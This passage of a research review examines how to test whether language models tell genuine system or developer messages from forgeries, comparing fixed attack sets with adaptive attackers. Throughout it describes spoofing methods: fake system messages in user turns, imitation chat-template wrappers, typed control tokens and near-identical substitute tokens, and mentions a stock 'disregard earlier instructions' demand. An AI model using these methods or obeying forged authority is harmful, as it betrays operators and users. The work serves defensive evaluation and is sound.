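# Fixed Sets of Forged Messages and Adaptive Attackers as Tests of Whether Language Models Recognize Real Authority

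## Real and forged authority, and two ways to test for it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads text from several parties: the company that built it, the business that runs an application on it, the person typing, and the web pages and programs it consults. Some of these parties should have more authority than others. A shop's instructions to its customer-service assistant should outrank a customer's, and a customer's should outrank a sentence on a web page. But all of them reach the model as text, so anyone who can put text in front of it can imitate a party with more authority. A forged message is one sent through a low-authority channel and made to look as if it came from a higher one. *Authority discrimination* is a model's ability to give each message the authority of the channel it really came through, even when it appears to come from another.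 Researchers test this ability either with a list of forgeries written in advance or with an attacker who adjusts the forgeries to the model, and the two methods can give very different results for the same model.

A system message, which carries the highest authority in the conversation, might give the model a four-digit PIN and forbid it to reveal the number. The user then asks for the PIN in a message containing a few lines that imitate a second system message permitting the release. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) use guarded PINs like this one in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, and include forged system messages among their test attacks.

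### How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages and gives each one a role, a label for where the message came from. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public account of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever builds the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (the output of programs such as a web search). The application, not the model, assigns the roles. In the PIN case, the application therefore stores one system message and one user message, and the forged lines are part of the user message.

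A set of formatting rules called a chat template turns that list into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model reads only this sequence. OpenAI's Harmony library, for example, takes messages labelled system, developer and user and returns one list of tokens. In the output shown in the library's description, each message starts with a reserved marker called a control token, followed by the name of the role, a second control token, the text, and a third control token that closes the message.

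An attacker can type the characters that people use to write a control token, but this does not produce the token itself unless there is a flaw in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the typed characters become several ordinary text tokens and that only the chat template can insert the reserved token.

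So the model can identify who sent the forged lines from the stream alone, by looking back to the last real control token that opened a message and reading the role next to it, which is "user". Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) could do this with just two layers. But ordinary training does not force a model to learn this rule, because cruder rules work about as well on ordinary conversations. Short requests mostly come from users and blocks of structured data mostly come from tools, so a model can infer the role from style. It can also rely on anything that resembles a message header. Both rules give the right answer until somebody writes a message to exploit them. The serving software does not have to infer the source of any message, because it attached the labels.

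### What the instruction hierarchy asks of a model

Knowing the sender matters because models learn to treat senders differently. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority, and that this enabled many known attacks. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow that ranking. Under this scheme, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher one, such as a request that a car-sales assistant speak Spanish. If the two do conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction if it can, and refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

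OpenAI later placed developer messages between system and user messages. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instead distinguishes Anthropic, the operators who build on its service, and end users. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out the problem for any number of levels and works through the case of five.

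Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response lies in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the PIN case, the system message allows only responses without the PIN, while the user asks for one that includes it. No response can satisfy both, so the user's request is dropped and the PIN stays secret.

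Now suppose the software really had sent the permission, as a second system message. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a later message supersedes an earlier one of equal rank, so the model should hand over the number. The same words therefore call for opposite behavior depending on the channel that carried them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) concludes that labeling text correctly is a security requirement for the software around the model, because training gives text under a privileged label more influence. That influence is also why forgery is useful to an attacker, who would gain nothing from the disguise if the model gave every source equal authority. Edelman and colleagues describe attacks of this type as exploiting the hierarchy, whereas many older attacks tried to make the model forget it.

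### Who sent it, who wins, and what the model refuses to anyone

If the model prints the PIN, it may have treated the forged lines as a real system message, which is a failure of authority discrimination. Or it may have correctly attributed them to the user and obeyed the user anyway. That is a failure of instruction priority, which concerns whose instruction prevails once the senders are known. In that case, a plain demand with no forgery might have worked just as well.

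A good outcome is no easier to interpret. A model that keeps the PIN secret may have spotted the forgery, or it may be generally reluctant to print anything that resembles a password, whoever asks. Refusing harmful or sensitive requests is useful in its own right, but it isn't evidence that the model can tell a system message from an imitation.

Two control conditions can separate the effect of the forgery from the model's willingness to do the task. Sending the plain demand without the forged lines shows how much the forgery contributed, and sending the same request through the genuine channel shows how much of the resistance is refusal of the task. Edelman and colleagues used tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model does simulated office work with tools, and planted forged user messages in the tool output. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the malicious tasks when the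 request was forged and 28.6% when it came from the real user. The forgery was therefore about as persuasive as a real request, and the model's roughly 70% resistance came from the tasks themselves, not from recognizing the forgery. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 22.0% for the forgery and 34.8% for the real user, which suggests that the channel did affect its behavior. The set-up favored the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool output without the software filtering them.

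### False acceptance and false rejection

A model can err in either direction. *False acceptance* is obeying a forged authority, and *false rejection* is ignoring a genuine one. Each has a rate:

$$\text{false acceptance} = \frac{\text{forged messages obeyed}}{\text{forged messages sent}}, \qquad \text{false rejection} = \frac{\text{genuine messages ignored}}{\text{genuine messages sent}}.$$

A model commits a false acceptance when it gives up the PIN on a forged permission, and a false rejection when it still withholds the PIN after the real system has released it. A model that ignores every permission, real or forged, has a perfect false acceptance rate of zero but a false rejection rate of 100%. Nobody would deploy that model, but training readily produces milder versions, such as a model that refuses whenever a password comes up.

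Wallace and colleagues noted that never following lower-ranked text would stop prompt injections (attacks that hide instructions in text the model should treat as data), but would badly damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Their own trained model regressed on two sets of permissible requests that they had built to test for this problem.

Guo and colleagues' results show this trade. Some of their training tasks contain harmless requests that an attacker program has reworded to look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. They also tested models on cases where the higher-ranked message expressly allows the PIN's release. When they left the harmless-request tasks out of training, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average score on the tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Anyone who compared only robustness would have preferred the model that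 refused too often.

Such controls mostly check whether a model still serves a legitimate user. A test of whether the model can tell real authority from forged authority should also include genuine system messages, ideally worded the same as the forged ones so that only the channel differs.

### The fixed-set rate and the adaptive rate

Most published figures concern false acceptance, and they come in two forms. Let $T$ be a collection of tasks, such as guarding various PINs, and let $s(t,a)$ equal 1 if the model does what the attacker wants on task $t$ when it receives message $a$, and 0 if it does not. For a fixed list $S$ of attack messages, the success rate is the plain average:

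$$R_{\text{fixed}}(S) = \frac{1}{|T|\,|S|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{a \in S} s(t,a).$$

A set of forged messages is "fixed" if it doesn't change in response to the model under test, however the messages were first produced. Guo and colleagues made one of their fixed sets by running an attacker program against a different version of the model and saving the messages the program produced.

An adaptive attacker keeps going. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use the term for attackers who change their strategy to counter a particular defense and spend considerable resources on doing so. The attacker program of Guo and colleagues works in a loop: it proposes a message, learns whether the model broke the rule, revises the message and tries again until its budget runs out. Against the PIN, it might see a refusal, alter the layout of the fake system message or the reason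 given for the release, and send the new version. With a budget of $k$ attempts per task, the success rate is

$$R_{\text{adaptive}}(k) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{1 \le i \le k} s(t,a_i),$$

where the attacker picks each $a_i$ after seeing the results of $a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}$. The maximum is there because one success is enough. A PIN that leaks on the ninth attempt has leaked.

On the same tasks, the adaptive rate is at least as high as the fixed-set rate if the attacker can also use $S$ and has enough attempts to try every message in it. The attacker then does at least as well on each task as the best message in $S$, which does at least as well as the average message. With fewer attempts, the result still holds in expectation, because an attacker who draws one message from $S$ at random matches the fixed-set rate on average, and further attempts can only add successes. Without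 access to $S$, a weak attacker program can easily do worse than a good list.

Part of the gap between fixed-set and adaptive success rates arises because one is counted per message and the other per task. Imagine ten messages and ten tasks, where each message works on exactly one task and no two work on the same one. The fixed-set rate is 10%. An attacker who sends all ten messages on every task has a success rate of 100%, without learning anything from the answers. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, with an average of about 33 attempts per task. If every attempt had independently had a 1.5% chance, 33 of them would have produced at least one success about 39% of the time. This is only a rough estimate because tasks differ in difficulty, but it is a reason not to credit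 the whole difference between a per-message rate and a per-task rate to the attackers' ingenuity. A fairer comparison counts a task as lost if any message in the fixed set succeeds on it.

After that correction, the rest is an empirical question. Both rates would be zero for a model that read roles only from control tokens and ranked those roles properly. A model that had only learned to recognize the messages in $S$ could have a rate of zero on the list but be fooled by the first rewording. The inequality is consistent with both cases. The outcome depends on the model, the quality of the list, the attacker's skill and budget, and what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish access to the model's internals, to its output probabilities, and to the finished text alone.

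*Target-matched forgeries* fall between the fixed list and the adaptive attacker. Unlike a generic list, they imitate the format or style of one particular model, but they do not change in response to its answers. An example would be a fake system message in the PIN-guarding model's own template. The line between these forgeries and adaptive attacks is not sharp. In one experiment, Edelman and colleagues tried a range of imitation control tokens on each model and kept the style that worked best. This method uses the model's answers, but only to choose a style from a prepared range.

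Research on image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. The attacks there are adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make the program misclassify them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradients, which an attacker uses to find the small change to the image that will help most. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the two remaining defenses, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, still classified 47% of attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. In response, researchers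 began to test their defenses routinely with adaptive attacks. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen newer defenses, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. Often the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without working out what it would take to break their own.

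## Fixed sets of forged system and developer messages

The acceptance rate on a fixed set of forgeries is easy to measure, but interpreting it requires knowing what the forgeries look like, what instructions they contain, how the researchers judge compliance, and how the model responds when the real authority sends the same words.

### The parts of a test item

Guo and colleagues build each item around a "task skeleton", which consists of a genuine instruction from a high-ranking role, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. A language model drafted the skeletons. The researchers kept those whose grader passed a few good sample replies and failed a few bad ones, then reviewed the remaining skeletons by hand. They chose tasks that are easy once the model has settled whose instruction to follow, such as including a given word, writing valid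 JSON (a data format) or avoiding emoji. A model could fail a hard task without having obeyed a forgery.

A forged message has a channel, which is the real role of the slot it is placed in, and a claimed role, which is the role its text imitates. A forgery gains authority only if the claimed role outranks the channel. OpenAI ranks four roles (system, developer, user and tool), which gives six such pairs. Five of them involve a fake system or developer message: a developer message, a user message or a tool output can pose as the system, and a user message or a tool output can pose as the developer. A result for one pair may not hold for another. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini with attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game about guarding passwords. The model resisted 86% of the attacks when the instruction under attack was a system message and 76% when it was a developer message.

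The forged message should request something harmless, so that a model that refuses because the request is harmful isn't credited with detecting the forgery. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conflicts between instructions of different priority, leaves out requests for harmful content for this reason. Asking the model to stop writing in JSON is a better test than asking it to reveal a PIN it was told to guard, which is a borderline case.

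A grader then has to decide whether the model complied. The PIN grader in IH-Challenge counts only the exact four digits, so a model that spelled the number out in words would pass. Because this grader is a program, it at least makes the same mistake every time. Guo and colleagues report two errors by a language model acting as judge. In one, the system message called for a lower-case label, the attacker asked for a capital letter, and the model answered in lower case. In the other, the model kept to JSON although the attacker wanted plain text. The judge counted both as successful attacks. Errors like these matter most when models rarely accept forgeries. If a judge wrongly reported a success for one safe reply in a hundred, it would report about two acceptances for a model that had ignored all 200 forgeries in a test.

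The last part is the matched control, in which the real authority makes the same request. A result from Zhang and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a control. They asked models to find the shortest username in a tool's output, which also contained a planted question meant to divert them. LLaMA-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 0%. It also scored 0% without the planted question, but 91% when the whole task arrived in a single user message. The model could not do the task in the original layout even without an attack, so its score under attack doesn't show whether the attack worked.

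Guo and colleagues' control for needless refusal gives permission to release the PIN in the original system message, not in a later one. So a model that ignored every later change of instructions, real or forged, would pass both this control and the forgery test.

### The Impersonation test

Guo and colleagues' Impersonation test puts a fake system message in the user's slot. In the one example they print, which targets a guarded PIN, the user message poses as a record of earlier system instructions. It introduces a numbered priority scale, places the real system message low on it, and lists several invented instructions with higher numbers. These cancel the original prohibition, forbid a refusal, and order the model to include the PIN in a longer summary. A made-up heading then marks where the user's message supposedly begins.

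The example is a crude imitation. OpenAI's hierarchy has no numbered priorities, and the example does not copy the chat template. It states a rule under which certain lines of a user message count as system instructions, and it works only if the model accepts that rule. A model gets the same score whether it resists by checking which channel the text came from or by recognizing a strange format that real system messages don't use.

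A failure is also ambiguous, because the example does more than claim system authority. It cancels earlier rules, dictates the form of the answer and bans refusals, and attackers use each of those tricks without any forgery. Guo and colleagues do not report how many messages the test contains or how much they differ from the printed example, so the test's score is weak evidence about other kinds of forgery.

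### What the public sets cover

To judge what a set leaves out, one needs a list of the forms that a forgery can take. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, offer one. Their catalogue, PIAtlas, sorts prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text. One class, *structural spoofing*, covers text whose layout imitates a trusted part of the conversation. It has five techniques:

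- plain-text labels and separators, such as a line naming the system as the speaker or a row of symbols implying that the data has ended;
- imitation control tokens, including copies of the markers that open or close a turn;
- structured-data disguise, meaning tags, settings or metadata that present the text as configuration or as a notice to the model;
- fabricated dialogue, such as an invented turn in which the assistant has already agreed;
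- counterfeit tool results, including fake error reports and fake retrieved documents.

Claims of authority in ordinary prose fall outside the class. Damianakis and Psounis call it social engineering when a person simply writes that they are the administrator. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) studies users who claim a privileged role without confirmation from any signal outside the model.

The class is also broader than forged authority. Damianakis and Psounis themselves report that vendors give tool output no authority and assistant turns little or none, so a user who fakes a tool result is claiming less authority than the user already has. The fake may still work, for instance if the model takes it as proof that somebody has approved the request, but then it misleads the model about a fact rather than about the sender's authority. The first three techniques most directly imitate a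 system or developer message.

Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates (attacks with the specific request taken out) from thirteen public benchmarks, and found structural spoofing in 35% of the templates. One of the researchers labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model on whether structural spoofing was present in 98.7% of them. The benchmarks cover prompt injection in general, and many test agents that read untrusted tool output. For several benchmarks, the attack types show which forms of imitation are used. Impersonation and IHEval are not among the thirteen but can be compared with them.

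| Set | Share of templates with structural spoofing | Forms documented | Role imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 94% of 36 | tagged notice | user |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 84% of 19 | fabricated answer | assistant |
| Agent Security Bench | 40% of 2,000 | fabricated answer | assistant |
| BrowseSafe | 33% of 1,079 | tagged notice, metadata field, separator | user, in the notices |
| PromptInject | none of 5 | none | none |
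| Impersonation | not counted | plain labels | system |
| IHEval | not counted | tagged notice, in one task | user |

Of these documented forms, only the one in Impersonation imitates a system message. Attacks in the agent benchmarks mostly imitate the user or the assistant. That makes sense for attacks planted in a web page or an email, but it leaves few tests of fake system and developer messages. AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and BrowseSafe do not list imitation control tokens as an attack type, though individual templates may contain some. Damianakis and Psounis also mention tool-shaped output in the agent benchmarks but do not give a count for each set.

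The number of templates can overstate their variety. The 2,000 templates in Agent Security Bench come from combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Only two of the wrappers use structural spoofing, and they produce 800 templates, or 40% of the set. Those 800 make up about half of all the structural spoofing in the thirteen benchmarks.

People who can revise their attacks use imitation more often. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by various defenses, and found structural spoofing in 76%. That figure measures how often attackers used spoofing, not how often it worked, and only about 1.4% of the distinct submissions in the competition reached their goal. It also comes from a single competition, and the sample over-represents messages that got the assistant to call its email tool.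 Still, a benchmark with half as much imitation as real attackers use, most of it in a few wrappers, represents those attackers poorly.

### Why role conflicts say little about forgery

The larger benchmarks of conflict between roles don't necessarily fill this gap. IHEval has 3,538 examples in nine tasks. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from whatever the user sends, and the user's message begins with an instruction to translate the text into Spanish. That message is labeled as the user's and doesn't pretend to come from anyone else, so a model that translates the text has failed to prioritize the system message, not to recognize the sender.

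Models in 2024 often failed to put higher-ranked instructions first. GPT-4o scored 91.9% when a single message contained the whole task and 70.0% when a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with it. Qwen2-72B, the best open model in the test, fell from 87.6% to 47.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that models were more likely to follow whichever instruction had the stricter wording, although tone should make no difference if the roles are clear. These results don't measure whether the models could spot a false label, because almost all the labels were true.

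This holds even where the researchers invented part of the conversation. In one task they wrote earlier turns that broke the system message's formatting rules, including replies by the assistant, and average accuracy fell from 79.6% to as low as 59.5%. But the invented replies carried the genuine assistant label, so a model that read every control token correctly would still attribute them to the assistant. A model could detect a fake assistant turn that an attacker types inside a user message, because that text lacks the genuine label.

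Two parts of IHEval come closer to forgery. The security tasks reuse attacks from Tensor Trust, some of which may imitate another role, but IHEval does not score those separately. The username task has a stricter version that wraps the planted question in AgentDojo's tagged notice, which is written as if it came from the user. When the user's instruction was also strict, average accuracy was 30.3% with the bare question and 16.7% with the notice. The false identity may not explain the whole drop, because the notice is also marked as important and includes a demand to be handled before the user's task.

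### An illustration: three acceptances in 200

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers send a model 200 forged system messages and it obeys three. The acceptance rate is 1.5%. With so few acceptances the true rate could easily be higher or lower, and Wilson's formula, a standard interval for proportions, gives the range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

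With $\hat p = 0.015$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ (for 95% confidence), the interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%.

If the model obeys none of the 200 forgeries, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate $p$ may be higher. The chance of seeing no acceptances is $(1-p)^{200}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1.5%. A model that obeys one forgery in 67 therefore still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

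Both calculations treat the forgeries as random draws from some source, such as a program that writes fake system messages. Let $w_f$ be the fraction of the source's output that takes form $f$, and $p_f$ the fraction of forgeries of that form that the model obeys. The test then estimates

$$p = \sum_f w_f \, p_f .$$

An attacker can ignore the weights and use whichever form has the highest $p_f$. Suppose 98.5% of the source's forgeries use plain labels, which never work on this model, and 1.5% copy its chat template, which always works. The true rate for the source is then 1.5%, so we would expect three acceptances in 200. An attacker who notices that the three accepted forgeries all copied the template can send only that kind and succeed every time.

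A form of forgery that the source never produces has zero weight in the result, so the model could obey it every time without changing the measured rate. Drawing a million more forgeries would make the interval around that rate very narrow, but the rate would still apply only to forgeries from that source.

Repeated wordings also reduce the number of independent observations. Suppose the 200 forgeries consist of five wordings, each tried on 40 different PINs, and the outcome depends only on the wording. The researchers then have only five independent observations. If none of the five wordings works, the upper limit on the share of the source's wordings that work is about 45%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent observations would give. Agent Security Bench repeats wordings in the same way, with five wrappers and 400 tool names.

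Spreading the forgeries more widely helps, but leaves fewer of each kind. Three forms of imitation and five pairs of channel and claimed role make fifteen combinations, so 200 forgeries allow about 13 for each. If the model obeys none of the 13 in one combination, the upper limit on the rate at which it obeys forgeries of that kind is still about 21%. A set needs far more than 200 forgeries to cover many combinations and measure each one well.

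### How a set becomes too easy

Researchers often collect attacks because the attacks worked on some model, but later models improve. One of OpenAI's internal sets, which Guo and colleagues use, contains conversations people wrote while attacking previous OpenAI models. An older public example is Gandalf Password, based on a 2023 game in which players try to extract a password. GPT-5-Mini resisted 99% of the attacks in this set both before and after Guo and colleagues gave it extra training in the instruction hierarchy, so the set could not show whether the training helped.

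How difficult a set is also depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o withstood 91.2% of the Tensor Trust attacks that tried to gain access without the password, while LLaMA-3.1 70B, released the same year, withstood 24.4%. A score near 100% may therefore mean that a model handles forgeries well in general, or only that it resists the ones in this set.

Publication speeds up the process. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into one corpus of 444,498 distinct attacks, under a license that lets anyone reuse it, and they intend their catalogue to guide the training of more robust models. Guo and colleagues released their own training tasks. Training-based defenses often reuse the attack types of Open-Prompt-Injection. The sets also borrow from one another. IHEval takes material from Tensor Trust, AgentDojo and SEP, and SEP shares 542 templates with TaskTracker.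 A developer can thus train on part of a benchmark without opening it. Developers should train on the forgeries they know about, but afterwards those forgeries are no longer a fair test of how the model handles ones it has not seen.

Overlap of this kind makes contamination possible but doesn't prove that any particular model was affected. A direct check is to write new forgeries in the same forms as the published ones and compare how often the model obeys each set. If a model obeyed 1% of the published forgeries and 8% of the new ones, with the same requests and grader, the most likely explanation would be familiarity with the published set.

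A set with few forms of forgery makes the problem worse, because a model can learn to recognize forgeries by how they look instead of where they came from. After enough training against messages like the one in Impersonation, a model might ignore anything that contains numbered priorities. Its score on the set would rise to 100%, but it would also ignore a real system message that contained numbered priorities.

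## Experiments that vary one feature of the forgery

A list of hundreds of forged messages can still leave out the one disguise that works on a particular model. Researchers can measure how much the disguise matters by keeping the request the same, changing one feature of its presentation, and comparing the success rates. In several such experiments from 2025 and 2026, models that almost always resisted a request in one disguise usually obeyed it in another, even though no attacker had adapted to them.

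### The same request in the model's own template

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) planted malicious requests in tool output, using the benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent. In InjecAgent, a poisoned tool response is meant to make an assistant call a harmful tool or leak the user's data. The plain version of each attack was a stock demand to disregard earlier instructions, followed by the request. The wrapped version used the same words but put the demand inside an imitation of the target model's system message and the request inside an imitation of a user message. Although these forgeries were matched to the target model, they were not adaptive attacks.

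On AgentDojo, wrapping raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, it raised the average from 15.13% to 45.90%, but the models differed widely. GLM-4.5 carried out 0.0% of the plain requests and 57.3% of the wrapped ones, so a test using only plain requests would have found no vulnerability. Qwen3-235B's rate rose from 8.5% to 39.4%, while Grok-2's barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template separates the roles only lightly, so imitating it gives a request little authority.

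The effect of wrapping also depended on the benchmark. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b resisted nearly all plain requests on both benchmarks, but it carried out 14.2% of the wrapped ones on InjecAgent and 51.4% on AgentDojo.

Chang and colleagues then tested each model with other models' templates. GLM-4.5 obeyed at most 0.3% of the InjecAgent requests in any of the six foreign templates. A foreign template can even work less well than no template. Llama 4 Maverick obeyed 50.1% of plain requests but only 14.0% of those in GLM-4.5's template. But a foreign template can work if it resembles the model's own. Kimi-K2 obeyed 53.7% of requests in Qwen3's template, not far below the 67.3% for its own. They scored the resemblance by comparing a model's internal representations of two templates, and attacks succeeded more often as the score rose.

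An attacker can therefore get useful results by guessing a model's template. The gpt-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%, even though OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's template. Guessing worked poorly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where five of the seven borrowed templates did worse than plain text on the same benchmark. If a fixed set uses only one template, models with similar templates will get low scores and models with different ones will get high scores, and neither score is much evidence of how well the model identifies senders.

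When Chang and colleagues replaced the template's characters with look-alikes from other alphabets, the success rate against Qwen3 on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for plain text. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but the look-alikes change both the characters and the tokens that the model receives, so these experiments could not show which change caused the drop.

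### The look of a marker and the token behind it

A model receives each token as a number, its identifier, and has a learned set of values, or vector, for each one. Control tokens have reserved identifiers. Typed characters should not produce these identifiers, but in open-weight models they usually do. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that they could analyze and that came with a chat template and control tokens. When they put the written forms of the control tokens into user messages, all 256 tokenizers turned such text into reserved identifiers.

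The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens as plain text. With the setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still let a forgery through. The share was 84.7% for the Qwen family and zero for the models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The setting covers only tokens that the publisher registered as special, and many publishers don't register the markers around tool calls and reasoning.

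If the software converts typed characters into a real control token, the model receives the same stream that it would receive for a genuine message. Even a model that read control tokens perfectly would be fooled, so the attack's success reflects an error in the software. Chang and colleagues tested models through hosted services, where the provider decides how to encode a typed marker, so their success rates may include both software errors and model errors.

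Yang and colleagues changed the tokenizer so that text inside a message can never produce a reserved identifier, and the template layer writes those identifiers directly. They call this nameless tokenization because the control tokens no longer have a name that anyone could type. This method let them show a model the same forged marker either as ordinary text or as real control tokens, separating the marker's appearance from its identifier.

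Five models received simple tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a passage that ended with an instruction to print a certain code. The forged version made it look as if the user's message had ended after the passage, the assistant had briefly replied, and a new user message had given the instruction. The models printed the code 62.4% of the time with no marker, 92.8% with the markers as ordinary text, and 99.9% with real control tokens. The markers' appearance therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and the real token identifiers added another 7.1. Misspelled markers worked about as well as correctly spelled ones in ordinary text, at 93.0%.

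Those results do not fully generalize. The rates were so close to 100% that the identifier could add little. When Yang and colleagues reworded the instruction as a routine verification step, the three rates were 85.0%, 92.0% and 90.8%. The appearance raised the rate by 7.0 points, and adding the identifier did not raise it further.

The picture changed when they added one sentence to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it:

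| Model | No marker | Marker as ordinary text | Real control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

For Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, one sentence stopped nearly all plain injections, but forged turns still succeeded almost every time, so a test with only plain injections would have overstated the protection. The same sentence protected Gemma 4 against every version of the injection but did not protect gpt-oss-20b against any. On Qwen3.8, the forgery succeeded less often than the plain request. The effect of a forged marker varied too much across these five models to summarize in a single number.

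The forged turn in this table imitates another user message, which has the same rank as the message it is hidden in, and the defensive sentence could reasonably apply to it too. Its success shows that the models misidentified where the passage ended, not that they would give a user the authority of the system.

Yang and colleagues also tested a fake system message without the defensive sentence, and their defense made this attack more successful overall. With real control tokens, the fake system message succeeded 46.9% of the time, less often than the plain request. After nameless tokenization had reduced the markers to ordinary text, it succeeded 68.0% of the time. The rise came from three of the five models and was largest for Llama 3.1, from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that removing the identifiers leaves the forged text inside the live user message. This may explain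 the rise. With real tokens, the instruction sits in a finished system message, followed by a new, empty user message, and some models seem to answer the latest message and pass over the earlier one. With ordinary text, the instruction is part of the message that the model has to answer. The higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the claim of system authority had more influence on the model.

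### When the real token matters

Reserved tokens had a much larger effect in a second experiment. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) placed a fake system message in tool output on InjecAgent and encoded its markers as either reserved or ordinary tokens, with the same characters in both versions. Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens makes the text a few tokens longer, which might affect a model, so in the comparison condition they kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere until both versions had the same number of tokens.

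Attacks meant to make the model call a harmful tool succeeded 97.8% of the time with the reserved tokens and 39.7% without them on Llama 3.1 8B, 71.1% and 11.1% on GLM-4.5, and 84.8% and 26.2% on Seed-OSS 36B. Across both types of attack in the benchmark, the difference for these three models ranged from 39 to 66 points. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8 points on the harmful-tool attacks and about zero on data theft. Qwen3-8B usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, and when Zhan and colleagues suppressed that reasoning, the difference on the harmful-tool attacks rose from 8 points to 50. The model seems to have needed the reasoning to work out from the text that a new message had begun when the real tokens were missing.

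The real identifier seems to matter most when the model would otherwise resist, which may explain why its effect was 7 points in one study and up to 66 in another. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so their results on that model can be compared. In Yang and colleagues' basic setting, where the model obeyed 63% of the requests with no marker, the identifier made a difference of 0.3 points. With the defensive sentence, the difference was 48 points, close to the 58 that Zhan and colleagues measured. An easy request hides the effect because nearly every version of it succeeds.

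The choice of measurement can also hide an effect. An earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B split the markers into single characters and found no effect, with the probability of the attacker's tool call going from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues repeated the split but counted completed attacks, and the success rate fell by 54 points. The earlier experiment had used cases in which the probability was already near its maximum, which left almost no room to show a difference.

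Zhan and colleagues also let an attacker search for substitutes after the software had turned every marker into ordinary tokens. The best of six respellings fixed in advance succeeded in 52.8% of cases against Llama 3.1. The best of more than a hundred candidates, chosen by trying them on separate cases, succeeded in 92.2%. This candidate replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector was close to the control token's. A tester with only the six respellings would have concluded that the defense stopped almost half the attacks.

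### Forged and genuine requests compared

Commercial providers can stop users from producing real control tokens, and their models might then be expected to do better. Edelman and colleagues gave the attacker no access to control tokens and found that forged user messages in tool output still worked on every commercial model they tried. To separate the forgery's effect from a model's general willingness, they divided the two acceptance rates:

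$$\text{acceptance ratio} = \frac{\text{share of malicious tasks carried out when forged}}{\text{share carried out when the real user asks}}$$

A ratio of 100% means that the forgery was as effective as a real user, and zero means that the model never obeyed it. The results for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 given earlier belong to a set of six, all on AgentDojo's office tasks:

| Model | Ratio | Forged user message | Real user asks |
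|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
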